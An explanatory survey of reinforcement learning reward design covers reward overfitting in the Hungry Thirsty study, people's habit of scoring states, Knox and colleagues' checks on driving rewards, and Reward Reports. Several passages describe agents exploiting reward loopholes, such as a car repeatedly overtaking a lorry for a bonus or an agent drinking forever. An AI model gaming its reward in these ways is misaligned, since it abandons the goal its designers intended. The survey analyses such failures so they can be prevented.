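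ADOPS changes a bonus only where it would alter which action is best. Suppose action A leads to a true return of 10 and no bonus, while action B leads to a true return of 8 and a bonus of 5. The agent would prefer B, by 13 to 10. ADOPS cuts B's bonus to just under 2 so that A stays ahead, but it would leave a bonus of 1 untouched. On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS outperformed both the plain bonus and the earlier safe methods. The method relies on the agent's estimates of these returns, which may be wrong. Bahrpeyma also notes that the proof assumes training settles on a stable policy.

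In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) asked a small model that can interpret pictures and text which of two images from a simulated robot task was closer to the goal. A second network learned a potential from the answers. The potential is 0 at end states and below 0.9 elsewhere, so that it stays smaller than the reward of 1 for success.

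The agents learned faster than with the sparse reward alone on all five main tasks. On the button-pressing task, they also outperformed agents trained with a hand-written dense reward, although only 59% of the model's answers were correct in a separate check. When the researchers added similar learned scores directly to the sparse reward, without the potential-based form, the errors interfered with learning on three of the five tasks. They also tested replacing the model with a source of answers whose accuracy they could control. Agents still learned to open a door when every answer was wrong, though mostly wrong answers tended to slow early learning.

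Here the potential changes during training, which complicates the guarantee. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms still cancel if each step uses the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Müller and Kudenko instead recompute all stored rewards after each update. This creates a series of separate shaping problems, each with its own guarantee, but the theorem doesn't cover how an agent learns while moving from one to the next. For this reason, *Length Value Model*, which derives a potential from a prediction of how much text a language model has left to write, recommends freezing the predictor before training.

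Training methods for language models often depart from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools and rewards each step with a difference in potential. But it rescales rewards across groups of answers, and its potential only approximates the value of a state. The paper therefore uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward and doesn't claim that the guarantee covers the whole system.

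## What trial-and-error tuning does to a reward function

When a designer edits a single reward formula until the trained agent does well, any edit may change the goal. Knox and colleagues also suspected that repeated edits fit the formula to one algorithm and make it less useful with others, but they knew of no research on this. Booth and colleagues studied both problems, first by training agents on thousands of reward functions and then by watching 30 people design their own.

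### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

The researchers modified the food-and-water world in which Singh and colleagues had searched for optimal rewards. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the grid is either six by six or four by four cells. As before, the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

The task metric is still the number of steps without hunger. A good agent goes to the water when it is thirsty, then goes to the food and eats until it becomes thirsty again.

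Booth and colleagues write each reward function as four numbers, which are, in order, the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. The metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. Because the researchers know the metric, they can check whether a shaped reward still leads to the right behaviour.

### Overfitting a reward to a learning context

In machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on the examples used to train it but poorly on new ones. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to reward functions, with learning contexts in place of examples. A reward function r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ such that

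M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

Here D is the wider range of contexts in which people might use the reward, and M is the average task metric of the resulting agents. Suppose agents trained with reward A stay fed for 80 steps per episode under the algorithm used for tuning, but for only 10 steps under each of three other algorithms. Agents trained with reward B stay fed for 60 steps under all four. A is better in the context where the designer tested it, but its average over the four algorithms is 27.5, compared with 60 for B, so A is overfit.

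Overfitting a reward function to one context is harmless if the designer will only ever use it there, but it is a serious problem for researchers who compare algorithms on a shared reward function. If they tuned the reward with one algorithm, that algorithm has an advantage. The same problem affects experiments that remove a component of an algorithm to see whether it helps, because performance may drop only because researchers tuned the reward with the component in place.

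### The computational experiments

The first experiments used Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate of the return for every action in every state. Booth and colleagues built reward functions from nine possible values between −1 and 1, then removed the functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. For each one, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes in each setting. They varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The score was the number of steps without hunger over the whole of training, so it depended on both how fast the agent learned and how well it eventually performed.

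The second set of experiments compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, three algorithms that use neural networks. These take much longer to train, so the researchers tested only 107 reward functions. Participants in their user study had written these functions, all of which led to the right behaviour in easy layouts.

For each pair of settings, the researchers ranked the reward functions by score and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

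| Reward functions | Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

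A correlation of 0.12 means that if one of two reward functions does better with the first algorithm, it has only about a 56% chance of doing better with the second. Testing a reward function with one algorithm therefore revealed little about how it would do with another.

Some rewards scored very differently depending on the algorithm or discount factor. Over 5,000 episodes, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, or about 46 steps without hunger per episode compared with one every 47 episodes. The researchers had picked this reward because the gap was so large, so luck probably exaggerated it. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000 (the midpoints of their confidence intervals), which is still a ninefold gap. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] also did far better with γ = 0.8 than with γ = 0.99, scoring about 94,000 compared with 13,000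 over 1,000 further runs.

The correlations are harder to interpret because scores vary by chance from run to run, which lowers the correlation even between two repeats of the same experiment. The published table doesn't compare any setting with itself, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. The set of 107 reward functions is also too small to distinguish a weak relationship between algorithms from none, although it is large enough to rule out a strong one.

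Changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best. With γ = 0.5, a meal nine steps away counts for only 0.2% of an immediate one. Some reward functions may therefore have dropped in the ranking because they now defined a different task, rather than because they were harder to learn from. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the task, yet the correlation between the rankings at the two learning rates was also low, at 0.11.

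The best reward function also changed in nearly every comparison. With γ = 0.99 it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and with γ = 0.5 it was [−1, −1, 0, 1]. The exception was the comparison between PPO and A2C, which both did best with [0, 0, 1, 1], the plain metric. It beat every shaped reward the participants wrote.

### How 30 practitioners designed rewards

For the user study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities. They call the participants experts, but all but one were students. The group included 17 PhD students, five research master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. All had used or studied reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

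Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They received $40, plus $10 if their final choice ranked among the ten best. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. The first 12 worked on the larger grid but struggled so much that the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller one.

Participants tried about four reward functions on average, and all but two tried more than one. Nearly all also added shaping, although the algorithms could learn without it.

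To test whether each submitted reward encoded the task, the researchers calculated the best behaviour under it and compared that behaviour's metric score with the score of the best behaviour under [0, 0, 1, 1]. They did this for different positions of the food and water, because each reward had to work in all of them. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) therefore made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one layout. A better algorithm would not have helped, since the calculation assumed perfect optimisation.

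The researchers also looked for overfitting in the 22 participants they could assess, who had each tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all the rewards these participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

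The 68% is weaker evidence of overfitting than the computational experiments. A participant counted as having overfitted if any reward they had discarded beat their final one with any of the three algorithms by at least 20,000 points, which is only four steps per episode. The formal definition also requires the final reward to be the better one under the algorithm and settings the participant chose, but the test didn't account for these. Some participants may therefore have just chosen badly. Even so, an hour of tuning often ended with a reward that was worse, under standard conditions, than one the participant had already tried.

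### Scoring states by how good they are

The recorded comments help explain the invalid rewards. Most participants (83%) treated the reward for a state as a rating of how good it is to be in that state. They gave the highest reward to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the lowest to being both, and something in between to the other two states. One participant decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to being thirsty but not hungry. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state.

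Participant P25 reasoned in this way and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water, drink forever and never eat, even though the values seem to rank the four states sensibly.

Their paper doesn't include the arithmetic. The following calculation is not theirs, and it leaves out discounting and the end of the episode for simplicity. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry all the time and thirsty on at most about one step in ten. It therefore earns at least

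0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.17 per step

On the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. The agent's chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A successful trip earns the following:

- Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- Eating: with a 10% chance of thirst per step, the agent eats ten times on average. Nine of these meals leave it neither hungry nor thirsty and the last leaves it thirsty, so it earns 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65.
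- Walking back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1) = −9.

Even a successful trip earns 2.35 points over 28 steps, whereas staying at the water and drinking for 28 steps would earn about 4.8. On the other 61% of attempts, the agent becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back, losing 1 point per step. Averaged over all attempts, the agent loses about 1.7 points by setting out for the food.

The obvious repair is to stop rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, for example by changing 0.3 to −0.1, but this isn't enough. By the same method, drinking still scores higher, at −0.19 per step compared with about −0.24 for repeated trips to the food. The larger problem is the penalty of 1 for being both hungry and thirsty, which the agent receives at every step all the way back. Participant P5 noticed this effect in their own reward and concluded that the penalty was too high. Being thirsty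 as well as hungry lowers the reward by 1.3 points per step in P25's design, compared with 0.04 in the best reward that Singh and colleagues found.

Whether a reward function works can also depend on the layout. Booth and colleagues found that participant P23's reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. The same rough method gives about 0.45 per step for drinking. It gives about 0.62 per step for repeated trips to the food if the food is three steps away, but only 0.38 if it is nine steps away. A designer who tested this reward function only with food and water in adjacent corners would see the agent behave as intended.

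Even designers who know that rewards accumulate still need to work out the totals. P23, one of the few who understood the danger of accumulating rewards, warned during the session against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The reward reported for P23 nevertheless gives 0.5 for that state.

### The same habit in people who train animals

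People without technical training make a similar mistake. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people recruited online to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each move, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

The researchers then added up the responses for a loop in which the dog walks along the path and cuts back through the garden to where it started. For 36 of the 39 participants, the total was positive, so a dog that maximised its total reward would have walked in circles and never entered the house.

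Most participants fell into two groups of 17. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded the dog for being in a permitted place, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of Booth and colleagues' participants scored states in a similar way.

Most people also expected dogs to take total reward into account, with 92% saying that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues suggest that people use reward to comment on whether an action was right. This works well with a learner who understands reward that way, but reinforcement learning algorithms don't. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over several simulated days. Many gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave a net positive reward for the loop.

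### Are goals easier to specify than rewards?

These results suggest that people might do better by stating the result they want and leaving out the numbers. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with people who mostly had no training in AI. Serena Booth also led the Hungry Thirsty study.

In the main experiment, 15 participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they had to specify the behaviour as a goal and as a reward. They stated the goal by selecting the facts that should be true at the end. They wrote the reward by filling in a table with points for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true. The researchers accepted a reward if maximising it could reproduce the behaviour in the video.

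Participants got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals, which had been expected to be easier. The usual mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve.

The difference between goals and rewards mostly disappeared in two follow-up experiments. When the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a simpler version of the suitcase task, in which people gave points for facts alone, another 15 got 67% right with either method. A separate group of 15 chose which of three videos matched a given specification, and they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

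The scoring was more lenient towards rewards. A reward could count as correct even if it made several behaviours equally good, as long as the one in the video was among them, whereas a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Without the rewards that allowed such ties, the figure for rewards in the main experiment falls from 47% to 38%, still higher than for goals. Participants nevertheless preferred goals. In the main experiment, writing rewards took about 80% longer and felt like more work, and 87% of participants found goals easier to specify.

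This finding counters the idea that ordinary people can't write reward functions, but it doesn't contradict the Hungry Thirsty results, because the tasks differed. Rani and colleagues used tasks in which nothing happened by chance and the agent could not get stuck in a loop. P25's reward failed because the agent could collect 0.3 points repeatedly and because thirst made the trip to the food risky. A person who scores states by how good they are can succeed in the suitcase task and still make P25's mistake in a task with repetition and chance.

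### How far the findings extend

Booth and colleagues studied one small gridworld with a known metric. The grid's size makes the invalid rewards more worrying, since practitioners could not reliably specify the task even with only four numbers to choose. The implications for overfitting are less clear. Designers had few opportunities to shape a reward based only on hunger and thirst, and a realistic reward with many terms would give them more. But the near-zero correlations may reflect something particular to this task, such as the choice between staying at the water and risking a long walk.

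The study also differs from most practical work in having a known metric. Without one, it would be hard to determine how many rewards were wrong in a similar study of driving.

No later study has repeated the whole experiment elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues used the same gridworld to study how people choose between existing reward functions. In *LiveTune*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues (2023) gave the design task to seven people, who could change the reward while the agent was learning. Their agents averaged 86.5 steps without hunger, compared with 5.1 for the original participants who had used the same algorithm, DDQN. This suggests that fast feedback helps, but the evidence is weak because there were only seven people and they were compared with an earlier group. The study also didn't test the rewards with other algorithms. An agent trained this way has learned from a series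 of rewards, so its success doesn't show that the last one would work if used from the start.

In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on overfitting in other tasks. They trained PPO agents on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, varying one algorithm setting and one reward weight at a time, with 100 values of each. The best weight for distance from the landing pad varied greatly with the algorithm's settings, while the best weight for speed varied less and the best weight for tilting hardly at all.

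The researchers also compared tuning the reward weights alone, the algorithm's settings alone, and both together. In a task where a simulated humanoid must walk as far as possible, agents trained with the SAC algorithm scored 3,273 with default values. Tuning the reward raised this to 5,284, tuning the settings raised it to 4,881, and tuning both raised it to 6,033. In Lunar Lander and a task with a four-legged robot, tuning both generally brought no gain over the better of the two separate approaches. Dierkes and colleagues thus confirm that the best reward depends on the learning context, but the dependence varies by weight and task. They did not test how badly a reward tuned in one context performs in another.

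In a study of how tuned rewards hold up when the environment changes, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an automated search to tune a reward on two gridworld tasks with keys, doors and boxes. The agent earned the task reward plus points for satisfying artificial "needs" to see new views, pick things up, put them down and open doors or boxes. The search tested each candidate reward with only three training runs per task. When Metoyer retested the three leading candidates with ten fresh runs per task, all of them scored lower, and the top one fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 means constant success. The search had partly selected candidates whose first few runs happened to go well, and a designer who keeps whichever reward did best in a few training runs takes the same risk.

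Agents still learned better with the tuned reward than with the task reward alone on a task that had played no part in the search. But when Metoyer added an action that satisfied all the needs at once with no downside, average success on one of the tasks used for tuning fell from 0.83 to 0.14, which was worse than with no added reward. The search could not have favoured rewards that withstand this shortcut, because no agent could take it during the search.

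### Two acceptable kinds of trial and error

Knox and colleagues object to trial and error on principle, as well as because of overfitting. A reward function defines the problem and an algorithm is one candidate solution, so changing the reward function because one algorithm handles it badly defeats the purpose of defining the problem. For the same reason, they accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when observing an agent has changed the designer's understanding of the goal.

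A separate shaping reward is part of the solution, like the learning rate, so a designer may tune it freely. Booth and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their results and recommend defining the reward function twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn it. In Hungry Thirsty, a designer would keep [0, 0, 1, 1] as the true reward, judge every agent by it, and tune a second set of four numbers for training. The second set might still be overfit to one algorithm, but the designer could retune it for another without changing the true reward, which other researchers could use to compare algorithms fairly.

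Trial-and-error tuning differs from revising a reward function because the designer's understanding of the problem has changed. Suppose a designer rewards a car for arriving safely, then rides in it and finds that it never hits anything but brakes so late that it frightens passengers. The designer realises that passengers' experience matters and adds a term for it. Knox and colleagues accept such an edit if its only purpose is to measure the outcome the designer had overlooked. If the designer then adjusts the new term's weight until the car completes more trips, the edit no longer serves that purpose.

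A designer may not know which kind of edit they are making, since both kinds start from an agent that behaves badly. One test is whether the edit would still be right if a perfect algorithm were going to maximise the reward. The term for passengers' experience passes this test, but a bonus for not being thirsty fails it, because a perfect algorithm would find the water without the bonus.

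## Testing a reward function by hand before training

Before training, a designer can find many faults in a reward function by imagining a few trajectories and calculating the return of each. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks, most of which work this way, and applied them to the reward functions in their driving survey. A reward function that fails any of the first five checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

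| Check | Sign of trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of behaving, with no guarantee that the goal stays the same | Define the shaping separately, use a safe method or remove it |
| Mismatched preferences | Two trajectories in the opposite order to the one people agree on | Change the reward until the order matches |
| Undesired risk tolerance | A gamble ranks above a safe option at odds people would refuse | Change the reward until the acceptable odds match |
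| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour earns more than the same run without it | Stop rewarding the behaviour |
| Missing outcome | Something people care about has no effect on the return | Add it |
| Outcome counted twice | Two terms measure the same thing | Separate the terms so that each outcome counts once |
| Trial-and-error design | Edits whose purpose is to raise an agent's score | Edit only to measure outcomes better, or tune a separate shaping reward |
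| Incomplete description | No account of the reward, discount factor, time step or ending rules | Write all of it down, with reasons |

A preprint of the paper treats a missing outcome as a warning, but the 2023 journal version counts it as a fault. A reward function can pass all eight checks and still be wrong, because the designer tests only the trajectories and outcomes they think of.

### Comparing two trajectories

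People struggle to score drives consistently, but they can often say at once which of two drives is better. The designer therefore picks two drives that everyone would rank the same way, calculates the return of each, and checks that the better drive has the higher return. If it doesn't, the reward function has a fault, which is serious if people strongly prefer the drive with the lower return.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. The earlier example, with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, passes this test. The researchers could make the comparison for nine of the ten published reward functions they studied closely, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave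 the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The CARLA reward was one of the seven. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km and a crash at 60 km/h after 500 metres. The car earns 500 points for distance and 3 for its gain in speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. Its return is about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked. To rank this crash below parking, the designers would have to make the damage penalty about 25 million times as large. Even that would not be enough on a longer route, because the car earns another point for every metre it travels before it crashes.

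Five of the other failing reward functions rewarded the car for its speed at every step, so the reward for half a drive far exceeded the penalty for a crash. In the seventh, a parked car kept losing points for being below its target speed. At the six-minute time limit, its return was −3,711, compared with 175 for the crash.

The researchers had to assume speeds and route lengths that some papers did not give. The gaps are so large, though, that other reasonable assumptions would rarely change the order. One of the seven reward functions came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

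### Finding the indifference point

A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still encourage too much risk. The example car's reward function ranks a drive with a 10% chance of crashing, which has an average reward of 4, above staying parked.

To find out how much risk a reward function tolerates, the designer needs a safe option that the agent can always choose, such as staying parked, and the two possible results of a gamble. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the safe option:

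G(safe) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure)

For the example car, 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6. Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance, which is easier to judge. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half the route. Therefore

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

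With p = 5/6, the car completes five trips and travels 5.5 trip lengths for each crash. If a trip is 10 km long, the car crashes once every 55 km. Any car that travels further than this between crashes ranks above a parked one.

The designer then compares this distance with the risk that people accept. Knox and colleagues used the rates of police-reported collisions for American drivers aged 50 to 60, who crash least, and those aged 16 and 17, who crash most. They also estimated the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the teenage rate by 37. American law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so the limit of the risk society accepts lies roughly between the two teenage rates.

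Only two published reward functions had ranked a crash below staying parked, and both still favoured driving at very high crash rates. With the first, for driving through crowds, driving and parking had equal expected returns at one collision every 1.02 km. The second was for crossing junctions. A successful crossing returned 0.8, waiting until time ran out returned −1 and crashing halfway returned −10.1. Attempting to cross and waiting therefore had equal expected returns when the probability of success was 0.83. Since each crossing was only about 20 metres long, this equals one collision every 0.11 km.

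Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions ranked driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk teenager. The comparison is imprecise, partly because police reports miss many minor collisions, but those missing collisions are unlikely to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

By these figures, the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km. If the example car's trips are 10 km long, its crash return would have to be −1,995 to set the same standard, or about −75,000 to match a sober teenager's.

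The learning algorithm may shrink penalties this large. Knox warns that some algorithms clip rewards, which means they limit every reward to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a crash scores −1 and an arrival scores 1, whatever values the designer wrote. The agent would then take any drive with a better than even chance of success.

### Would a heavy penalty teach the car to stay parked?

A car with a realistic crash penalty may never learn to drive. Suppose an untrained car crashes on half its drives. Its expected return is −20 if a crash returns −50, and about −37,500 if a crash returns −75,000. Staying parked returns 0, which is higher in both cases, so the agent may learn to stay parked and get no more practice driving.

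Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or define shaping separately from the true reward. They also argue that no fixed, lenient penalty solves the problem, because the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. In the example, a car that crashes on half its drives would rank above a parked one only if the crash penalty were less than 10 points. But with that penalty, the fully trained car could crash on almost half its drives and still rank above a parked one.

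For this reason, Knox and colleagues want the true reward to reflect the acceptable risk from the start, and they use the temporary shaping described earlier to soften the penalty. This is a good argument for keeping leniency out of the true reward, but they did not train a car this way to show that it would learn. They list such a demonstration among the tasks for future research.

### Testing a suspected loophole

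A loophole is a way to earn more reward by behaving worse. Designers usually discover one by watching a trained agent do something odd and then asking whether the reward encourages it. Knox and colleagues suggest a more rigorous test. The designer takes a trajectory with the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and estimates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

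One of the surveyed reward functions gave 0.5 points for overtaking another vehicle. Suppose the designer of the example car adds the same bonus, and the trained car repeatedly lets a lorry pass so that it can overtake it again. If the car overtakes ten times in one trip, it earns 10 + 5 = 15. Without the nine repeats it earns 10.5, so the reward function encourages the behaviour and the designer should change the function. If the repeats had lowered the return, the designer would instead need to find out why the algorithm hadn't learned something better.

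The designer can also apply the test to imagined behaviour, and so can use it before training. It is most useful for finding subtle loopholes, which are hard to spot by watching the agent because they limit its performance without ruining it.

The overtaking bonus is also unsafe shaping, because passengers want to arrive and overtaking is only sometimes a means to that end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues from theory that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. A task is vulnerable when the agent cannot often visit high-reward states but can often visit states with good prospects and little reward of their own. The example car fits these conditions fairly well, since it can arrive only once per trip but can be in a good position on the road at almost any time.

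For designers who do use shaping, Knox recommends plotting the true return and the shaped return during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is learning to collect the shaping bonus instead of achieving the goal.

### Missing outcomes and outcomes counted twice

If the reward function has no term for an outcome, that outcome doesn't affect the agent's reward. The example car gets a reward of 10 for arriving whether it drives smoothly or brakes so hard that its passengers feel ill. To look for such gaps, Knox and colleagues listed eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel use, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on the world outside.

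The researchers judged that all ten reward functions they studied closely lacked at least one of these, though they call this judgement highly subjective. Designers had most often included time, collisions and progress. Official measures have similar gaps. For example, California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel per disengagement, which occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. This measure covers only distance and one kind of unwanted event. It can also mislead, because a cautious safety driver who frequently takes over prevents collisions but makes the car look worse.

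Adding an outcome to a reward function is often harder than noticing that it is missing. A designer could base a term for obeying the law on the penalties for breaking it, but these include fines, time lost in court and possibly time in prison, which have no common unit. Satisfaction surveys could measure passengers' experience, but the answers may be biased, and a survey after every ride would annoy passengers. Whether passengers book the same service again might be a better measure.

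Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. The idea has precedent, because government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

Counting an outcome twice distorts the weights. Suppose the example car's crash return of −50 already includes 10 points for repairs, and the designer adds a separate term for repair costs. A crash now returns −60, and the indifference point moves from five successful trips per crash to six. The designer can't just delete one of the terms, because the crash penalty also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues recommend splitting the crash penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car,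 then removing the repairs because the separate term already covers them.

### How discounting changes the result

The calculations for the driving papers left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. Knox justifies this by distinguishing the problem's discount factor, which determines the return by which people judge a policy, from the algorithm's, which is a setting that makes learning more stable and can be lower. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the problem whenever a task has a natural end, because people do not discount when they judge outcomes and a discounted return is harder to interpret.

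To see what a discount factor means in practice, a designer can calculate how far ahead a reward keeps only 10% of its value:

time = (log 0.1 / log γ) × length of a time step

The table applies this formula to settings that Knox and colleagues collected from the driving papers.

| Task | γ | Time step | Time until a reward keeps 10% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 2.2 s |
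| Racing game | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 7.6 s |
| City driving | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 23 s |
| Roundabout | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 92 s |
| Lane changing | 0.99 | 2 s | 458 s |

The last four tasks share the same discount factor, but the time a reward takes to lose 90% of its value differs by a factor of 60 because the steps differ in length. In the first task, a car at 60 km/h covers only about 36 metres in that time.

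Discounting can also change how much risk is acceptable under a reward function. Suppose the example car's trip takes a minute, with γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds. At the start of the trip, the 10 points for arriving after 600 steps are worth 0.024, and a crash halfway is worth −2.45. The crash is discounted less because it comes earlier, so the car now has to complete about 102 trips per crash, instead of five, before driving ranks above parking.

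Discounting can also have the opposite effect. If a car earns a point for every metre, as with the CARLA reward, a 50-point penalty for a crash one minute ahead lowers its return by only 0.12, which is less than the point it would earn by gaining a single metre now. To find out which effect dominates, a designer has to repeat the checks with the discount factor included.

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where discounting turns the worst policy into the best one. An agent loses 1 point by moving from state A to state B. From B it can leave, which loses another point and ends the run, or return to A and gain γ points, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an agent that leaves as soon as it can has a total return of −2. An agent that circles forever loses 0.01 points every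 round, so its total return falls without limit. But the discounted return from A is −1 for circling and −1.99 for leaving.

In Yin and colleagues' example, this happens however close the discount factor γ is to 1, as they point out, but only because the reward for returning to A rises with γ. If a designer leaves that reward at 0.99 and raises γ to 0.999, circling scores about −5.5 and leaving scores about −2, so the correct policy scores higher.

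### How time limits and endings change the result

The length of a time step also affects any reward given at every step. In the junction task, the car lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds. Halving the time step without changing this number would double the penalty for each second of waiting, while the penalty for a collision would stay at 10.

Time limits matter for the same reason. The indifference point of 0.11 km per collision assumes a limit of 20 seconds, so a car that never moves loses 1 point. The same research used a 60-second limit at junctions with a blocked view. If only the limit changes, a car that never moves loses 3 points and the indifference point falls to about 0.047 km per collision. A designer might extend the limit to give the car a better chance, but above 202 seconds, waiting until time runs out scores lower than crashing halfway.

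Many time limits are not part of the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of those in the driving papers existed only to keep training manageable. When a limit is not part of the task, the algorithm has to treat running out of time differently from a true ending, such as an arrival or a crash. No more reward follows a true ending, so the final state has a value of 0. When time runs out, Knox and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the final state, because the agent could have continued. Without this correction, a car that loses points while it waits would seem to escape all further losses when time runs out.

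Yin and colleagues propose assigning an adjustable value to the end of a run. In their example, any value above about 1.01 makes leaving the best choice at γ = 0.99. This works because the run can end in only one way, but a car's run can end with an arrival or a crash. A bonus of 5 for both would change their returns to 15 and −45. The car would then need only three successful trips per crash, instead of five, to rank above a parked one. Knox advises keeping the end-of-run value at 0 except in highly unusual circumstances.

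### Keeping a record of the specification

These checks require the full specification, which only one of the ten closely studied papers gave. Knox and colleagues obtained most of the missing details from the authors but could not recover some of them. The first author of the CARLA paper could only suspect that the discount factor had been 0.99. The first author of a paper on highway driving did not know how much simulated time a step lasted and no longer had access to the length of the route.

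Knox and colleagues suspect trial and error whenever a paper doesn't explain where its reward function came from. They also conjecture that papers with missing details tend to have worse reward functions, though they did not test this. They advise writing out the full specification and the reasons for it, partly because doing so may reveal mistakes.

A description in a research paper is fixed at publication, whereas a system in use may change, and so may the conditions around it. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, therefore propose a document that developers start before they put a system into use and keep updating afterwards. It would complement two existing kinds of document: model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets. A Reward Report describes what the system optimises and has six parts:

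- System details: who develops the system, when they deploy it and whom to contact.
- Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures of performance and oversight, and the ways the system might fail.
- Institutional interface: the agencies and people involved, and how anyone affected can seek redress.
- Implementation: the reward, the algorithm, the environment, the data and their limitations.
- Evaluation: the tests, the conditions in which they took place and the standards the system has to meet.
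- Maintenance: how often the developers review the report, which events require an update, and a log of changes.

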